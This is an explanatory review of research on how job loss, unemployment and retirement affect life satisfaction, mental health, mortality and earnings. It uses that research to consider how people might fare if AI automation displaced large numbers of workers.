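# What research on retirement and job loss predicts about wellbeing after automation

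## What is lost when paid work stops, and how do researchers measure it?

Most working-age adults live on a wage. A job also fills their days, puts them among other people and gives them an answer when someone asks what they do. Economists, psychologists and epidemiologists have spent decades studying what happens to people's health and contentment when a job ends. Their research began long before anyone worried about artificial intelligence (AI), but it is now relevant to how people would fare if AI did most of what employers pay people for and large numbers stopped working, many of them for good.

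AI has so far changed hiring and tasks in some occupations without ending most paid work in any country, so evidence about wellbeing after automation has to come from people who stopped working for other reasons. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review from the AI company Google DeepMind, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) compare groups as different as the unemployed, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. They warn that none of these groups is a direct analogue for any particular future.

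When paid work stops, the most obvious loss is the wage, but in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson (2025) describes a job as a bundle that also includes structure, identity and purpose. Psychologists call these non-financial benefits the "latent functions" of work. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, the economist Ioana Marinescu (2025) thinks governments can replace the income, and more easily if AI makes the economy richer, but she expects it to be harder to replace what jobs add to happiness and meaning. Researchers who measure only one part of the bundle can therefore miss most of the harm or relief people experience when they stop working.

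### Four groups who stopped working

Most of the useful evidence concerns laid-off workers, retirees, lottery winners, and people who receive a disability pension. Their situations differ in at least five ways.

| Group | Did they choose to stop? | Did they keep their income? | Did they expect it? | Is it normal at their age and health? | Can they go back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laid off | No | In part, while benefits last | Seldom far ahead | No | Often |
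| Retired | Usually | In large part, through a pension | Yes, usually years ahead | Yes | In principle, though few need to |
| Lottery winners | Yes, if they stop at all | Yes, if the prize is large enough | No | No | Usually, while their skills last |
| Disability pensioners | No | In part, through a pension | Sometimes | Not for their age, but for their health | Only if their health allows |

These are typical cases, and some exceptions are large. Chan and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 percent of retirees feel they were forced out, for example by bad health, a lost job or a relative who needed care. Those retirees belong closer to the first row than to the second.

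The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years because their workplace closed, there was too little work or their post was abolished. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again. The bureau's companion note, *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), adds that 17.0 percent of the displaced men and 14.3 percent of the women had left the labor force, meaning they neither had a job nor were looking for one.

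Laid-off workers and retirees differ on nearly every factor at once, so comparing them cannot show which factor does the harm. The other two groups help separate the factors. Lottery winners have money but have not reached the age at which people normally stop working. Disability pensioners did not choose to stop, but they have a reason that other people mostly accept.

### What researchers measure

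*Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) is a guide for national statistics offices from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It separates three things that people in everyday speech call happiness: how they judge their lives, how they feel at a given time, and whether what they do seems meaningful to them.

*Life satisfaction* is a person's judgment of their life as a whole. Interviewers ask, in the wording of the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0 to 10. The question should come early in an interview, because talking about debts or illness first may change the answer.

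*Purpose* is the sense that one's life or activity has meaning. The OECD's question is how far people feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile", again on a scale from 0 to 10. Interviewers should avoid prompting people to think about achievements in one area, such as work. This matters a good deal when half the sample has no job. The polling company Gallup has asked a blunter question, which Stevenson quotes: "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?"

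*Daily mood* is how people feel from hour to hour. The cheap way to measure it is to ask about yesterday, as the UK's Office for National Statistics does when it asks people how happy and how anxious they felt. Because one person's yesterday may have been unusual, the OECD advises against using its own set of such questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. A more exact method prompts people several times a day on a handheld device to record what they are doing and feeling, but this is expensive and interrupts the experience being studied. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues therefore devised the Day Reconstruction Method, presented in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). People divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the commute, and note for each one what they did, who they were with, and how strongly they felt various emotions.

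The economists Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, set out how to turn such a diary into one number. For each activity, take the average score for positive feelings and subtract the average score for negative ones. The result is the activity's net affect. Then weight each activity by the share of waking time spent on it and add up:

mood over the day = sum of (share of waking time × net affect)

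This treats the difference between 2 and 3 as equal to the difference between 7 and 8, and assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. An alternative, the U-index, is the share of waking time in which a person's strongest feeling was negative. It requires only that each person can rank their feelings. But its value depends on which emotions the questionnaire lists, an objection that Knabe and colleagues credit to the economist George Loewenstein. If the questionnaire offers "ecstatic" in place of "happy", people will give that feeling lower scores, so a negative feeling will more often be the strongest, and more of the same day will count as unpleasant.

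*Mental-health scores* measure persistent symptoms. The four-item Patient Health Questionnaire asks how often in the past two weeks people have been bothered by problems such as "feeling down, depressed or hopeless". Each answer scores 0 to 3 points, and a total of 9 or more out of 12 counts as severe distress. A high score indicates a risk of illness but is not a diagnosis. Many studies of job loss use the General Health Questionnaire instead. *Questionnaire Module Main Survey*, from the large British household study Understanding Society, includes that questionnaire's item "Have you recently lost much sleep over worry?", with answers from "not at all" to "much more than usual". The comparison with "usual" is a weakness when people are out of work for a long time, because someone who has slept badly for three years can truthfully answer "no more than usual". Another item asks whether people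 have felt they were "playing a useful part in things". Losing a job could worsen the total score through that item alone, without any change in anxiety or sleep.

*Cognitive tests* measure how well people perform tasks, rather than how they rate themselves. In the US Health and Retirement Study, which has followed older Americans since 1992, an interviewer reads out ten nouns (one list begins with hotel, river and tree, according to the study's *The Aging Brain*). The person repeats as many as possible immediately, and again after about five minutes of other questions. The person also subtracts 7 from 100 five times in a row and counts backwards from 20. Under the scoring in the study's *Imputation of Cognitive Functioning Measures* (2026), the two word tests are worth up to 10 points each, the subtractions 5 and the counting 2, for a maximum of 27. The staff rotate four word lists so that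 people do not learn the words. Since 2018 some participants have taken the tests online, where scores on some tests seem to be slightly higher. A researcher who compares people before and after retirement therefore has to check whether a switch from telephone to online testing explains any apparent improvement.

Researchers take deaths and hospital stays from official registers, where no question wording can distort them.

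### Why the measures can disagree

A 50-year-old man who has been laid off might rate his life as a whole at 4, because he compares it with his life two years ago and with his friends' lives, and thinks a man his age should be earning. His diary for the same week might look fairly pleasant, because he slept late, walked the dog and cooked, though he finds little of it worthwhile. On a memory test, he might recall six out of ten nouns, the same as before he lost his job.

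Each of these answers is valid. Knabe and colleagues explain the first two by what each measure draws on. In their account, people need a standard of comparison to judge their lives, while their mood on a given day depends mostly on their experiences that day. They separate two opposing effects of unemployment on daily mood. The saddening effect is that an unemployed person may feel sadder than an employed one during the same activity. The time-composition effect is that the unemployed person spends fewer hours at work, which raises the day's average mood if work is less pleasant than leisure.

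A hypothetical example shows how the two effects can cancel out. An employed woman spends eight of her sixteen waking hours at work, with a net affect of 2, and eight at leisure, with a net affect of 5, so her day averages 3.5. An unemployed woman enjoys leisure less, with a net affect of 4, but has twelve hours of it. She spends the other four looking for work, with a net affect of 2, so her day also averages 3.5. On a Sunday, when neither works nor looks for work, the employed woman's net affect is one point higher.

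Mood and mental health can also differ, because people can have a bad day without being depressed or enjoy a day while they are depressed. Researchers therefore need to specify what they are measuring before they can answer whether stopping work makes people unhappy.

### Selection, and how to get round it

Even a perfect measure misleads if the people who stop working already differed from those who did not, a problem researchers call selection. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 workers aged 60, 200 are ill. Over the next year, 120 of the ill workers and 80 of the 800 healthy ones retire. If retirement has no effect on health, a survey at the end of the year will find that 120 of the 200 retirees are ill (60 percent), compared with 80 of the 800 people still working (10 percent). The retirees' rate of illness is six times as high only because ill workers were more likely to retire.

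Selection can also make retirement look better for wellbeing than it is, if healthy people with good pensions leave early to travel. Layoffs can look more harmful than they are, because managers who can choose whom to dismiss may start with people who are already struggling. An experiment would remove the problem, but laying people off at random would be unethical, so researchers use four main substitutes.

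In a panel study, researchers interview the same people repeatedly over years and compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones. The 120 ill retirees in the example were already ill at the first interview, so their health shows no change and the false gap disappears. Illness that begins between two interviews is still a problem, because someone who has a stroke in March and retires in June will show a decline in health that retirement did not cause.

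Factory closures help researchers separate the effects of job loss from those of poor health, because everyone loses their job, healthy or not. Researchers compare these workers with similar ones whose factory stayed open. Two things can still skew the comparison: some workers may have seen the closure coming and left early, and the town may have been declining anyway.

Researchers can also estimate the effect of retirement from pension ages, because the number of retired people changes abruptly at the age when a state pension becomes available, while health does not. Suppose that 30 percent of people just below the pension age have retired and 70 percent of people just above it, and that the older group recalls 0.2 fewer words on average. The rule has moved 40 people in every 100 into retirement. If the rule affects memory only through retirement, and ageing by a few months makes no difference,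 those 40 account for the whole drop, so retirement reduced their recall by an average of 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 words. Statisticians call the rule an instrument. The result applies only to people whose decision the rule changed, and it fails if the birthday also alters something else that matters, such as income. Researchers can make a similar comparison between countries with different pension ages, but other differences are more likely to affect the result.

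A lottery picks winners by chance, so winners and losers who held the same number of tickets were alike before the draw, and any later difference in their average wellbeing comes from the prize. But winners choose whether to quit work, so comparing those who quit with those who stayed reintroduces selection bias.

Disability pensioners are the hardest group to study because people must be in poor health to qualify for the pension. Following them over time is not enough to separate the pension's effect from the effect of the illness that led to it.

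### Comparing effects on different scales

A loss of one point in life satisfaction can't be compared directly with a loss of one word on a memory test, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SDs). An SD is the usual spread of scores among people. The textbook chapter *Inequality of wellbeing* gives the world's average wellbeing before COVID-19 as 5.3 points out of 10, with an SD of 2.3. The least happy tenth averaged 1.1 points and the happiest tenth 9.2. On this scale, a fall of half an SD is about 1.15 points. If scores followed a bell curve, that fall would move a person from the middle to below roughly 69 percent of people.

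If the SD on a 20-word memory test were 3 words, a loss of half an SD would be a word and a half. That loss and a half-SD loss of life satisfaction would be equally large relative to the ordinary differences between people, but not necessarily equally bad. The SD also depends on who is in the sample. One point of life satisfaction is 0.43 SD when measured against the worldwide SD, but 0.5 SD in a country where the SD is 2 points.

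### What counts as mass displacement

Mass displacement means that many people lose paid work to machines within a few years and have few comparable jobs to move to. There is no official threshold, but the idea has four measurable parts.

The first is the *share of people* affected. The 3.3 million Americans officially counted as displaced over three years are about 2 percent of the labor force, and displacing a fifth of all workers would be a different kind of event.

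The speed of job loss matters because workforces shrink through retirement. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, or 12.5 percent in five years. An occupation can shrink at that rate without layoffs if employers stop hiring, but losing 20 percent of its jobs in five years would require layoffs.

Job loss from automation may also be more *permanent*. Chan and colleagues point out that workers can typically expect to return to similar roles after an ordinary recession, whereas automation may abolish whole categories of job. Marinescu doubts that AI will automate most jobs in the medium run, because she thinks machines cannot yet do physical work cheaply enough. She expects many workers to move from intellectual to physical jobs. An accountant who ends up laying floors has lost comparable work but still has a wage and a regular place to go, so this is a mild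 case under the definition.

*Income replacement* is the share of former earnings that a person still receives. Someone who earned 4,000 dollars a month and now gets 2,400 has an income replacement of 60 percent. The definition leaves this figure open because forecasts differ. The scenarios that Chan and colleagues collect range from widespread unemployment to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, so the same loss of work could leave people poor or comfortable.

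No row of the table matches job loss from automation. As in a layoff, people would not have chosen to stop working, but like retirees, they might see it coming for years. Returning to work could be harder than it is for most laid-off workers today. Whether others regarded a healthy 40-year-old without a job as normal would depend partly on how common that was.

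## How much harm does losing a job do, and how long does it last?

The best overall estimates come from meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment* (Sterud, Lunde and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 studies that followed people of working age over time. Unemployed people scored 0.19 standard deviations (SD) higher on symptoms of depression, anxiety and distress than people with regular jobs. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.30 SD, so the gap could be very small or fairly substantial.

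If symptom scores follow a bell curve, the typical unemployed person has more symptoms than about 58 percent of employed people, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. *Factors associated with differences in perceived health among German long-term unemployed* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which 34 percent of unemployed people had psychological problems, against 16 percent of employed people. Raising every employed person's symptom score by 0.19 SD would increase the share with problems from 16 to about 21 percent. By this rough estimate, unemployment would explain about 5 of the 18 percentage points between the two groups. Much of the rest is probably due to selection.

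An average of 0.19 SD could also result from very different experiences. Everyone might have become slightly worse off, or one unemployed person in five might have become worse off by 0.95 SD while the other four did not change.

### Why the studies disagree

Sterud and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as low, which in the grading system they use means the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate. The studies' results also differ a great deal from one another, and about 89 percent of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

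Some of this is to be expected. "Unemployed" covers people whose factory closed, people who resigned and people who have never had a job. One survey may reach them after three months of unemployment and another after three years. If interviews are a year apart, someone who loses a job in February and finds another in June may never be recorded as unemployed. Unemployment benefits also differ between countries.

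Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing*, pooled 46 samples from 29 longitudinal studies in rich countries. Unemployed people scored 0.25 SD lower than employed people on life satisfaction and 0.22 SD lower on mental health. With an SD of 2 points, the gap in life satisfaction is half a point out of 10. None of the studies measured purpose, which is one of the things people most expect to lose along with work.

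Gedikli and colleagues also found wide variation. The average gap across all measures of wellbeing was 0.32 SD, but they estimate that the true gap ranges from roughly zero to about 0.7 SD in the middle 80 percent of settings. Sampling and measurement error explain less than 1 percent of the variation.

The harm differs by sex. Unemployed men's life satisfaction was 0.80 SD below that of employed men, while the gap for women was 0.52 SD. Both gaps are far larger than the overall figure of 0.25 SD because they come from a different, smaller set of samples, seven for each sex, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size. Other researchers have also found that unemployment hurts men more, probably because of what people expect of men, as discussed in the later section on why unemployment hurts.

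Unemployment and wellbeing affect each other. When Gedikli and colleagues modelled both at two points in time, unemployment predicted lower wellbeing later, and low wellbeing predicted later unemployment somewhat more strongly. They call this evidence preliminary, and parts of the model rest on as few as two samples. *Mental health affects future employment as job loss affects mental health* (Olesen, Butterworth and colleagues, 2013) reached the same conclusion using nine rounds of interviews from an Australian household panel.

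### How much of the harm survives stricter methods?

The most sceptical meta-analysis, Picchio and Ubaldi's *Unemployment and health* (2023), covers 327 estimates from 65 articles, on outcomes ranging from life satisfaction to hospital stays. In the 2022 working-paper version, 189 estimates show statistically significant harm, 136 show no clear effect and 2 show a benefit.

Because the studies use different scales, Picchio and Ubaldi convert each estimate into a partial correlation, which measures how closely unemployment and health go together once the study has adjusted for other factors:

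r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df (the degrees of freedom) is close to the number of observations. The average correlation is −0.033. It is strongest for mental health, at −0.048, and weakest for physical health, at −0.019. In size, all three are below the range of 0.07 to 0.17 that counts as small under a common rule of thumb in economics.

That rule of thumb is a poor guide here because a correlation depends on how many people are unemployed as well as on how much worse they feel. If 5 percent of a sample is unemployed, a correlation of −0.048 corresponds to a gap of about 0.048 ÷ √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.22 SD, ignoring the adjustment for other factors. This matches the gap in mental health that Gedikli and colleagues found, so part of the apparent disagreement about size comes from the difference in units.

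More seriously, the estimated harm shrinks as methods improve. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, Picchio and Ubaldi put the average correlation at −0.049 in studies that adjust only for observed differences. It falls to −0.020 in studies that mostly track changes within the same person, and to −0.010 in studies that use an instrumental variable or compare changes among people who lost their jobs with changes in a control group. Effects are also closer to zero when a plant closure caused the unemployment. Picchio and Ubaldi conclude that the harm becomes negligible, and sometimes disappears, once researchers account carefully for selection.

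This probably goes too far. Fewer than 30 of the 327 estimates use closures or similar events, and the estimates from the strictest designs are the ones in which Picchio and Ubaldi detect publication bias, so the corrected average depends heavily on the correction. Closures also affect few people, so a small correlation can correspond to a larger effect. If only 1 percent of a sample lost their jobs, a correlation of −0.010 would mean a gap of about 0.1 SD. Picchio and Ubaldi also left out studies of past unemployment, so their average excludes scarring. Still, the pattern is a good reason to distrust the largest estimates. An average effect on mental health of 0.1 to 0.2 SD seems more plausible than zero or the 0.5 SD that surveys taken at a single point in time tend to show.

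### Before the layoff, and the years after it

The measured harm of a layoff depends on which earlier interview is used as the baseline. Suppose a man rates his life at 7.2 three years before his layoff, at 6.8 one year before, when his employer's orders are falling, and at 6.2 just after. His rating has dropped 1.0 points since the first interview and 0.6 since the second. Using the second as the baseline leaves out the harm from months of worry before the layoff. But if the early drop came from an illness that also made him more likely to be laid off, using the first overstates the harm the layoff did.

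In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) used twenty rounds of interviews from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, to track life satisfaction before and after unemployment, layoffs, marriage, divorce, the death of a spouse and the birth of a child. Life satisfaction often began to change before an event, and the effect was often strongest around the time it happened. They found little evidence that men adapted to unemployment. For the other events, they could not reject the hypothesis that people adapted completely.

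The results for layoffs and for unemployment are compatible, because many people who are laid off find another job within a year or two, while the men who were still unemployed seem not to have got used to it.

*Back to baseline in Britain* (Clark and Georgellis, 2013) found much the same in eighteen rounds of the British Household Panel Survey. People adapted quickly and completely to marriage, divorce, widowhood and the birth of a child, but not to unemployment. The pattern was very similar for life satisfaction and for a twelve-item scale of psychological functioning, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one question.

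Many psychologists had expected people to adapt to almost anything. Set-point theory holds that each person has a baseline level of happiness and returns to it after good or bad events. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) tested this on more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. People reacted strongly to unemployment and then moved back towards their old level, as the theory predicts, but on average they did not fully recover, even after they had found work.

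The simplest comparisons suggest that the harm keeps growing the longer someone is unemployed. Among people unemployed for more than one or two years, Gedikli and colleagues found a gap in wellbeing of 0.76 SD, more than twice their overall average. The gap fell to 0.53 SD when they left out estimates they had converted from regression coefficients, which is a less reliable method. *Single transitions and persistence of unemployment are associated with poor health outcomes* links interviews with 57,911 people in the Dutch labour force to their tax records. Poor mental health was more common among people who had recently become unemployed than among those who had stayed in work, and the association with lasting unemployment was strongest for people out of work for five years.

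But the gap between unemployed and employed people can widen over time without anyone becoming less satisfied. In a hypothetical country where employed people average 7.5 on life satisfaction, 100 workers are laid off. Before the layoff, eighty of them rated their lives at 7.5 and twenty, who have long-standing health problems, at 6.5. The layoff lowers each person's rating by 0.5 points, so the group now averages 6.8, which is 0.7 below the employed. Two years later, the eighty have found jobs and the twenty are still unemployed. Those twenty still average 6.0, so the gap has grown to 1.5 points.

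Studies that follow the same people over time can partly avoid this problem. According to *Effects of a Health Promotion Program Based on a Train-the-Trainer Approach*, a meta-analysis by Paul and Moser (2009) found that the longitudinal data showed a curve rather than a steady decline, with symptoms worsening again after about 29 months of unemployment. Picchio and Ubaldi's results on duration are ambiguous enough that they changed their interpretation. In the working paper they wrote that short and long spells affect health about equally, but in the published article they described long spells as more harmful. The coefficients are almost identical in the two versions, and the confidence intervals for short and long spells overlap.

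There is therefore strong evidence that long-term unemployed people fare worst, but weaker evidence that the extra months themselves cause further damage. The panel studies do rule out, at least for men, the idea that most people who remain unemployed get used to it.

### Does going back to work undo the damage?

Finding a new job mostly reverses the harm of losing one, as far as symptoms go. Sterud and colleagues pooled estimates of how symptoms change when unemployed people find work. Symptoms fell by 0.19 SD after people found a job. They fell by 0.27 SD more among people who found a job than among people who stayed unemployed (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), and the estimates for this comparison were much more consistent.

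The second figure may be larger because people who remained unemployed got worse in the meantime. If their symptoms rose by 0.08 SD while those of the re-employed fell by 0.19 SD, the difference would be exactly 0.27 SD. But the two averages come from different sets of studies, so the match may be a coincidence.

The improvement and the initial 0.19 SD come from different people, so comparing them doesn't show that recovery is complete. The unemployed people who find jobs may also be the ones whose mood was already improving. If a woman's depression lifts in March, and she then has the energy to apply for jobs and starts one in May, it will look as if the job cured her depression.

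Life satisfaction seems to recover less fully than symptoms do. In *Scarring*, Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey (1999) analysed eleven rounds of the German panel and found that, across the whole sample, people who had spent more time unemployed in the past were less satisfied, an effect known as scarring. Current unemployment made less difference to people who had been unemployed a lot before, which they interpreted as habituation.

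Lucas and colleagues, using the same survey, found instead that people who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to a new spell. The two teams may disagree because they compared different things. In Clark and colleagues' analysis, the gap in satisfaction between employed and unemployed people with long histories of unemployment could be small because the employed ones were already less satisfied. A second layoff could then hurt as much as the first, even though it left people closer in satisfaction to others with a similar past. If so, the smaller gap would reflect lasting harm rather than resilience.

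### People who lose work young, and partners

Young people often become unemployed without being laid off, because they leave school and cannot find a first job. Picchio and Ubaldi found that unemployment was more harmful in younger samples. For each extra year of average age, the correlation between unemployment and health moved about 0.001 closer to zero. This implies a difference of about 0.02 between samples with average ages of 25 and 45, which is large compared with the overall average correlation of −0.033. Gedikli and colleagues found no significant effect of age, but they had only 13 samples. Average age is also a crude measure, since most samples mix young and old people.

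Long-term follow-up offers better evidence. *Unemployment and mental health scarring during the life course* (Strandh, Winefield and colleagues, 2014) used a Swedish study that questioned pupils at age 16, before they entered the labour market, and again at 21, 30 and 42. Those who were unemployed in their youth had worse mental health at all three later ages. A single period of unemployment later in life did not seem to have the same lasting effect, but people who were unemployed in two or three different periods of life had even worse mental health.

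This study is more convincing than most because the researchers interviewed participants at 16 and could therefore account for their mental health before anyone had looked for a job. They could not rule out problems that began between 16 and the first spell of unemployment, a period when many mental disorders first appear. All the participants also came from one region of one country.

A job loss can affect a whole household. *The effect of unemployment on the mental health of spouses* (Marcus, 2013) studied couples in Germany in which one partner lost a job because a plant closed. It compared changes in their mental health with changes among other couples, weighted to resemble them before the closure. Unemployment damaged the other partner's mental health almost as much as that of the person who lost the job.

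Other studies have found weaker effects on partners. In an Australian study by Bubonya and colleagues (2017), husbands showed little reaction when their wives lost a job. Wives' mental health declined after their husbands' job loss, but only if the husband stayed out of work for a long time or the couple had already had money or relationship problems. These results are more mixed than Picchio and Ubaldi suggest when they cite the study as contradicting Marcus and finding no effect on partners. In Picchio and Ubaldi's own analysis, the effect on partners and other relatives is clearly weaker than the effect on the unemployed person, though fewer than one in twenty of their estimates concern relatives.

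Marcus's result is therefore probably at the high end. But even if partners suffered only a third as much, counting only the people who lost their jobs would underestimate the harm.

### Do laid-off workers die earlier?

Surveys of self-rated health may also overstate the harm, a problem that death records avoid. People who are not working may describe their health as worse than it is, because illness is a more acceptable reason for being at home than failing to find a job. Picchio and Ubaldi cite research in which unemployment affected self-reported health much more than objective measures.

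Selection can still distort comparisons of death rates, so economists use the mass-layoff design. They use administrative records of every worker's employer and earnings to identify people who have worked at the same firm for years. They count these workers as displaced if they leave when the firm's workforce shrinks sharply, often by 30 percent or more, and compare them with similar workers who were not displaced. As with factory closures, poor health is then a much less likely reason for leaving.

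In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter applied this method to Pennsylvania workers in the 1970s and 1980s and matched them with death records up to 2006. Among men who had been with their employer for a long time, death rates in the year after displacement were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. The excess then fell sharply but was still 10 to 15 percent twenty years later.

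A 50 to 100 percent increase in the death rate in the first year adds few deaths, because few people of working age die in any given year. Among men with a normal death rate of 4 per 1,000 a year, it would mean 2 to 4 additional deaths per 1,000. Twenty years later, when the normal rate might be 20 per 1,000, an increase of 10 to 15 percent would mean 2 to 3 additional deaths per 1,000 every year. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that if this later excess continued indefinitely, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

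Managers still have some choice about whom to keep in a mass layoff, so Sullivan and von Wachter checked whether firms had chosen less healthy workers to lay off. They also checked whether unstable firms offered unhealthier work. They concluded that neither explained the result.

European registers show a different long-run pattern. Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie (2009), in *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?*, studied everyone who lost a job when a workplace closed in Sweden in 1987 or 1988. Men's risk of death was 44 percent higher over the first four years but not after that. Women's overall mortality did not rise. In both sexes, though, suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled in the short run.

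Findings about job loss and health can depend heavily on the amount of data, as two Danish studies show. *Job displacement and stress-related health outcomes* (Browning, Dano and Heinesen, 2006) followed a 10 percent sample of Danish men and found that displacement did not lead to hospital treatment for stress-related disease. *Effect of job loss due to plant closure on mortality and hospitalization* (Browning and Heinesen, 2012) used records for the whole population and covered a wider range of outcomes. It found higher mortality after job loss among men with a firm attachment to work, including more deaths from circulatory disease and suicide, and more hospital treatment for mental illness and alcohol-related disease. Suicides and early deaths from heart disease are rare enough that a smaller sample can easily miss an increase.

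*Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink, 2018) studied older men in the Netherlands whose firms closed suddenly. Their risk of dying within five years rose by 0.60 percentage points, or 6 extra deaths per 1,000 men. The estimate accounts for how many workers at each firm had died in earlier years, because firms with sicker workforces might be more likely to fail.

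Most of these studies find more deaths among men in the first few years. They differ on women and on whether the risk remains higher for decades. Part of the difference may be statistical, since a 10 percent excess is much harder to detect than a 50 percent one. Circumstances also differed. Many of the Pennsylvania workers lost their jobs during a deep industrial recession, in a country where health insurance usually came with the job. Swedish workers kept their health care and had more generous benefits. No one has shown how much of the gap each factor explains.

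The evidence on suicide is more consistent, though much of it is correlational. Picchio and Ubaldi describe a review by Milner and colleagues (2013) of 16 studies, which found that longer unemployment was associated with higher odds of suicide, especially within five years of the job loss. This association probably overstates the causal effect, because depression raises the risk of both suicide and long unemployment. Depression is a less plausible explanation for the rise in suicides after the Swedish closures.

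All these studies include everyone who was displaced, even people who started a new job the following month. The average effect on death rates may therefore understate the effect on people who do not find another job.

### The earnings that do not come back

A new job often pays less than the old one, and for long-serving workers the loss can last. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, developed the mass-layoff design with data from Pennsylvania. Workers who left a distressed firm after many years there lost an average of 25 percent of their yearly earnings in the long term. Their earnings began to fall before they left, much as life satisfaction does. Losses were substantial even for those who found new jobs at similar firms.

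Later research confirms that the losses are large, but their size depends on when and where people lose their jobs. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter added up American men's long-term earnings losses, giving less weight to later years. Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if they were displaced when national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

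Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, used the same method to compare earnings losses after job loss in seven European countries. Displaced workers lost the least in Denmark and Sweden. Losses were about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal, mainly because fewer people found work again. In all seven countries, part of the fall in wages came from leaving an employer that paid more than others for the same kind of worker. This loss can last even if the worker is as skilled as before.

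Lower earnings are one plausible reason that layoffs lead to earlier deaths. Sullivan and von Wachter found that workers who lost more earnings also tended to have larger increases in mortality. This held when they predicted each worker's loss from the pay premium of the industry or firm, which makes it less likely that poor health caused both the lost earnings and the deaths. But lost earnings are unlikely to be the only reason. Sweden is among the countries where displaced workers now lose the least earnings, yet men who lost their jobs in closures there in the late 1980s died at a markedly higher rate over the first four years.

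## Is retirement good or bad for health and happiness?

Retirees lose much of what laid-off workers lose, including the routine, the colleagues and the job title. But most of them expected it, and a pension replaces a large part of their wage. On average, retirement changes physical health very little and improves mental health slightly, which suggests that being without work doesn't cause most of the harm that follows a layoff. Some groups of men do die earlier after they stop working, though, and researchers disagree about why.

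### How pension ages reveal the effect of retirement

The pension-age method from the first section avoids the problem that illness pushes people into retirement. Americans can claim a reduced state pension at 62. People who turned 62 last month have, on average, the same health, habits and careers as people who will turn 62 next month, but more of the older group have retired.

*The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) found that reaching 62 raised the share of retired people by 17 percentage points in a sample of 8,113 people from the US Health and Retirement Study. Researchers can therefore attribute a sudden change in health at 62 to retirement, after allowing for gradual ageing.

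The estimated effect applies only to the 17 in every 100 people who stop working because a pension has become available. Of the others, perhaps 40 had already retired before 62 and 43 keep working past that age. The estimate is not affected by a builder who retired at 55 with a bad back, or by a surgeon who works until 75.

The people this method covers also retire at an age when others expect them to. According to *Heterogeneous associations of retirement with health and behaviors*, a study of 35 countries, the state pension age can influence even people outside the pension system, because they treat it as a reference point for when to stop working. The method therefore measures the effects of retirement under fairly favourable conditions, and can't show how a healthy 45-year-old would fare without a job.

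It also assumes that nothing else relevant changes at the pension age. That is doubtful in the United States, where most people become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, at 65, which is at or shortly before the age for a full pension. The estimate also often combines the effect of stopping work with the effect of receiving new income from the pension.

Researchers can check for some of these problems by repeating the analysis with a false pension age. *Retirement timing, living arrangements and mental health* (2026), a study of older Europeans, found no apparent effect on depressive symptoms with a threshold seven years too early. With the real pension ages, retirement reduced symptoms by 0.26 points on a 12-point scale (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.55). This is a small improvement, equivalent to one retiree in four having one fewer symptom.

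### The average effect on health

*Retirement and health outcomes in a meta-analytical framework* (Filomena and Picchio, 2022) covers 308 estimates from 85 articles published between 2000 and 2021. The table sorts them by whether health was significantly better or worse after retirement.

| Outcome | Better | No clear effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 33 | 60 | 12 |
| General and self-rated health | 24 | 17 | 5 |
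| Physical health | 14 | 47 | 10 |
| Use of health care | 13 | 30 | 1 |
| Deaths | 2 | 32 | 8 |
| All | 86 | 186 | 36 |

Deaths are the only outcome for which harmful results outnumber beneficial ones. A separate meta-analysis from the Dutch pension research network Netspar, *The causal effect of retirement on health* (2022), covers 576 results from 61 studies. In 36 percent of the results, retirement improves health, and in 15 percent it worsens it. Whether a study measures deaths or another health outcome explains more of the variation than any other factor. *A meta-analysis into the causal effect of retirement on health* (2020), a master's thesis with the same number of results and studies, reports that the remaining half are not statistically significant.

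Filomena and Picchio criticise the thesis for counting significant results instead of averaging effect sizes. Significance depends on sample size as well as effect size. If ten small surveys each estimated that retirement improves mental health by 0.05 SD, with a standard error of 0.04, none of the results would be significant, and a count would suggest that retirement has no effect. But pooling the surveys would give the same 0.05 SD with a standard error of about 0.013, which is strong evidence of a small benefit. Counting also gives more weight to studies that report many results, and the Netspar collection has more than nine per study.

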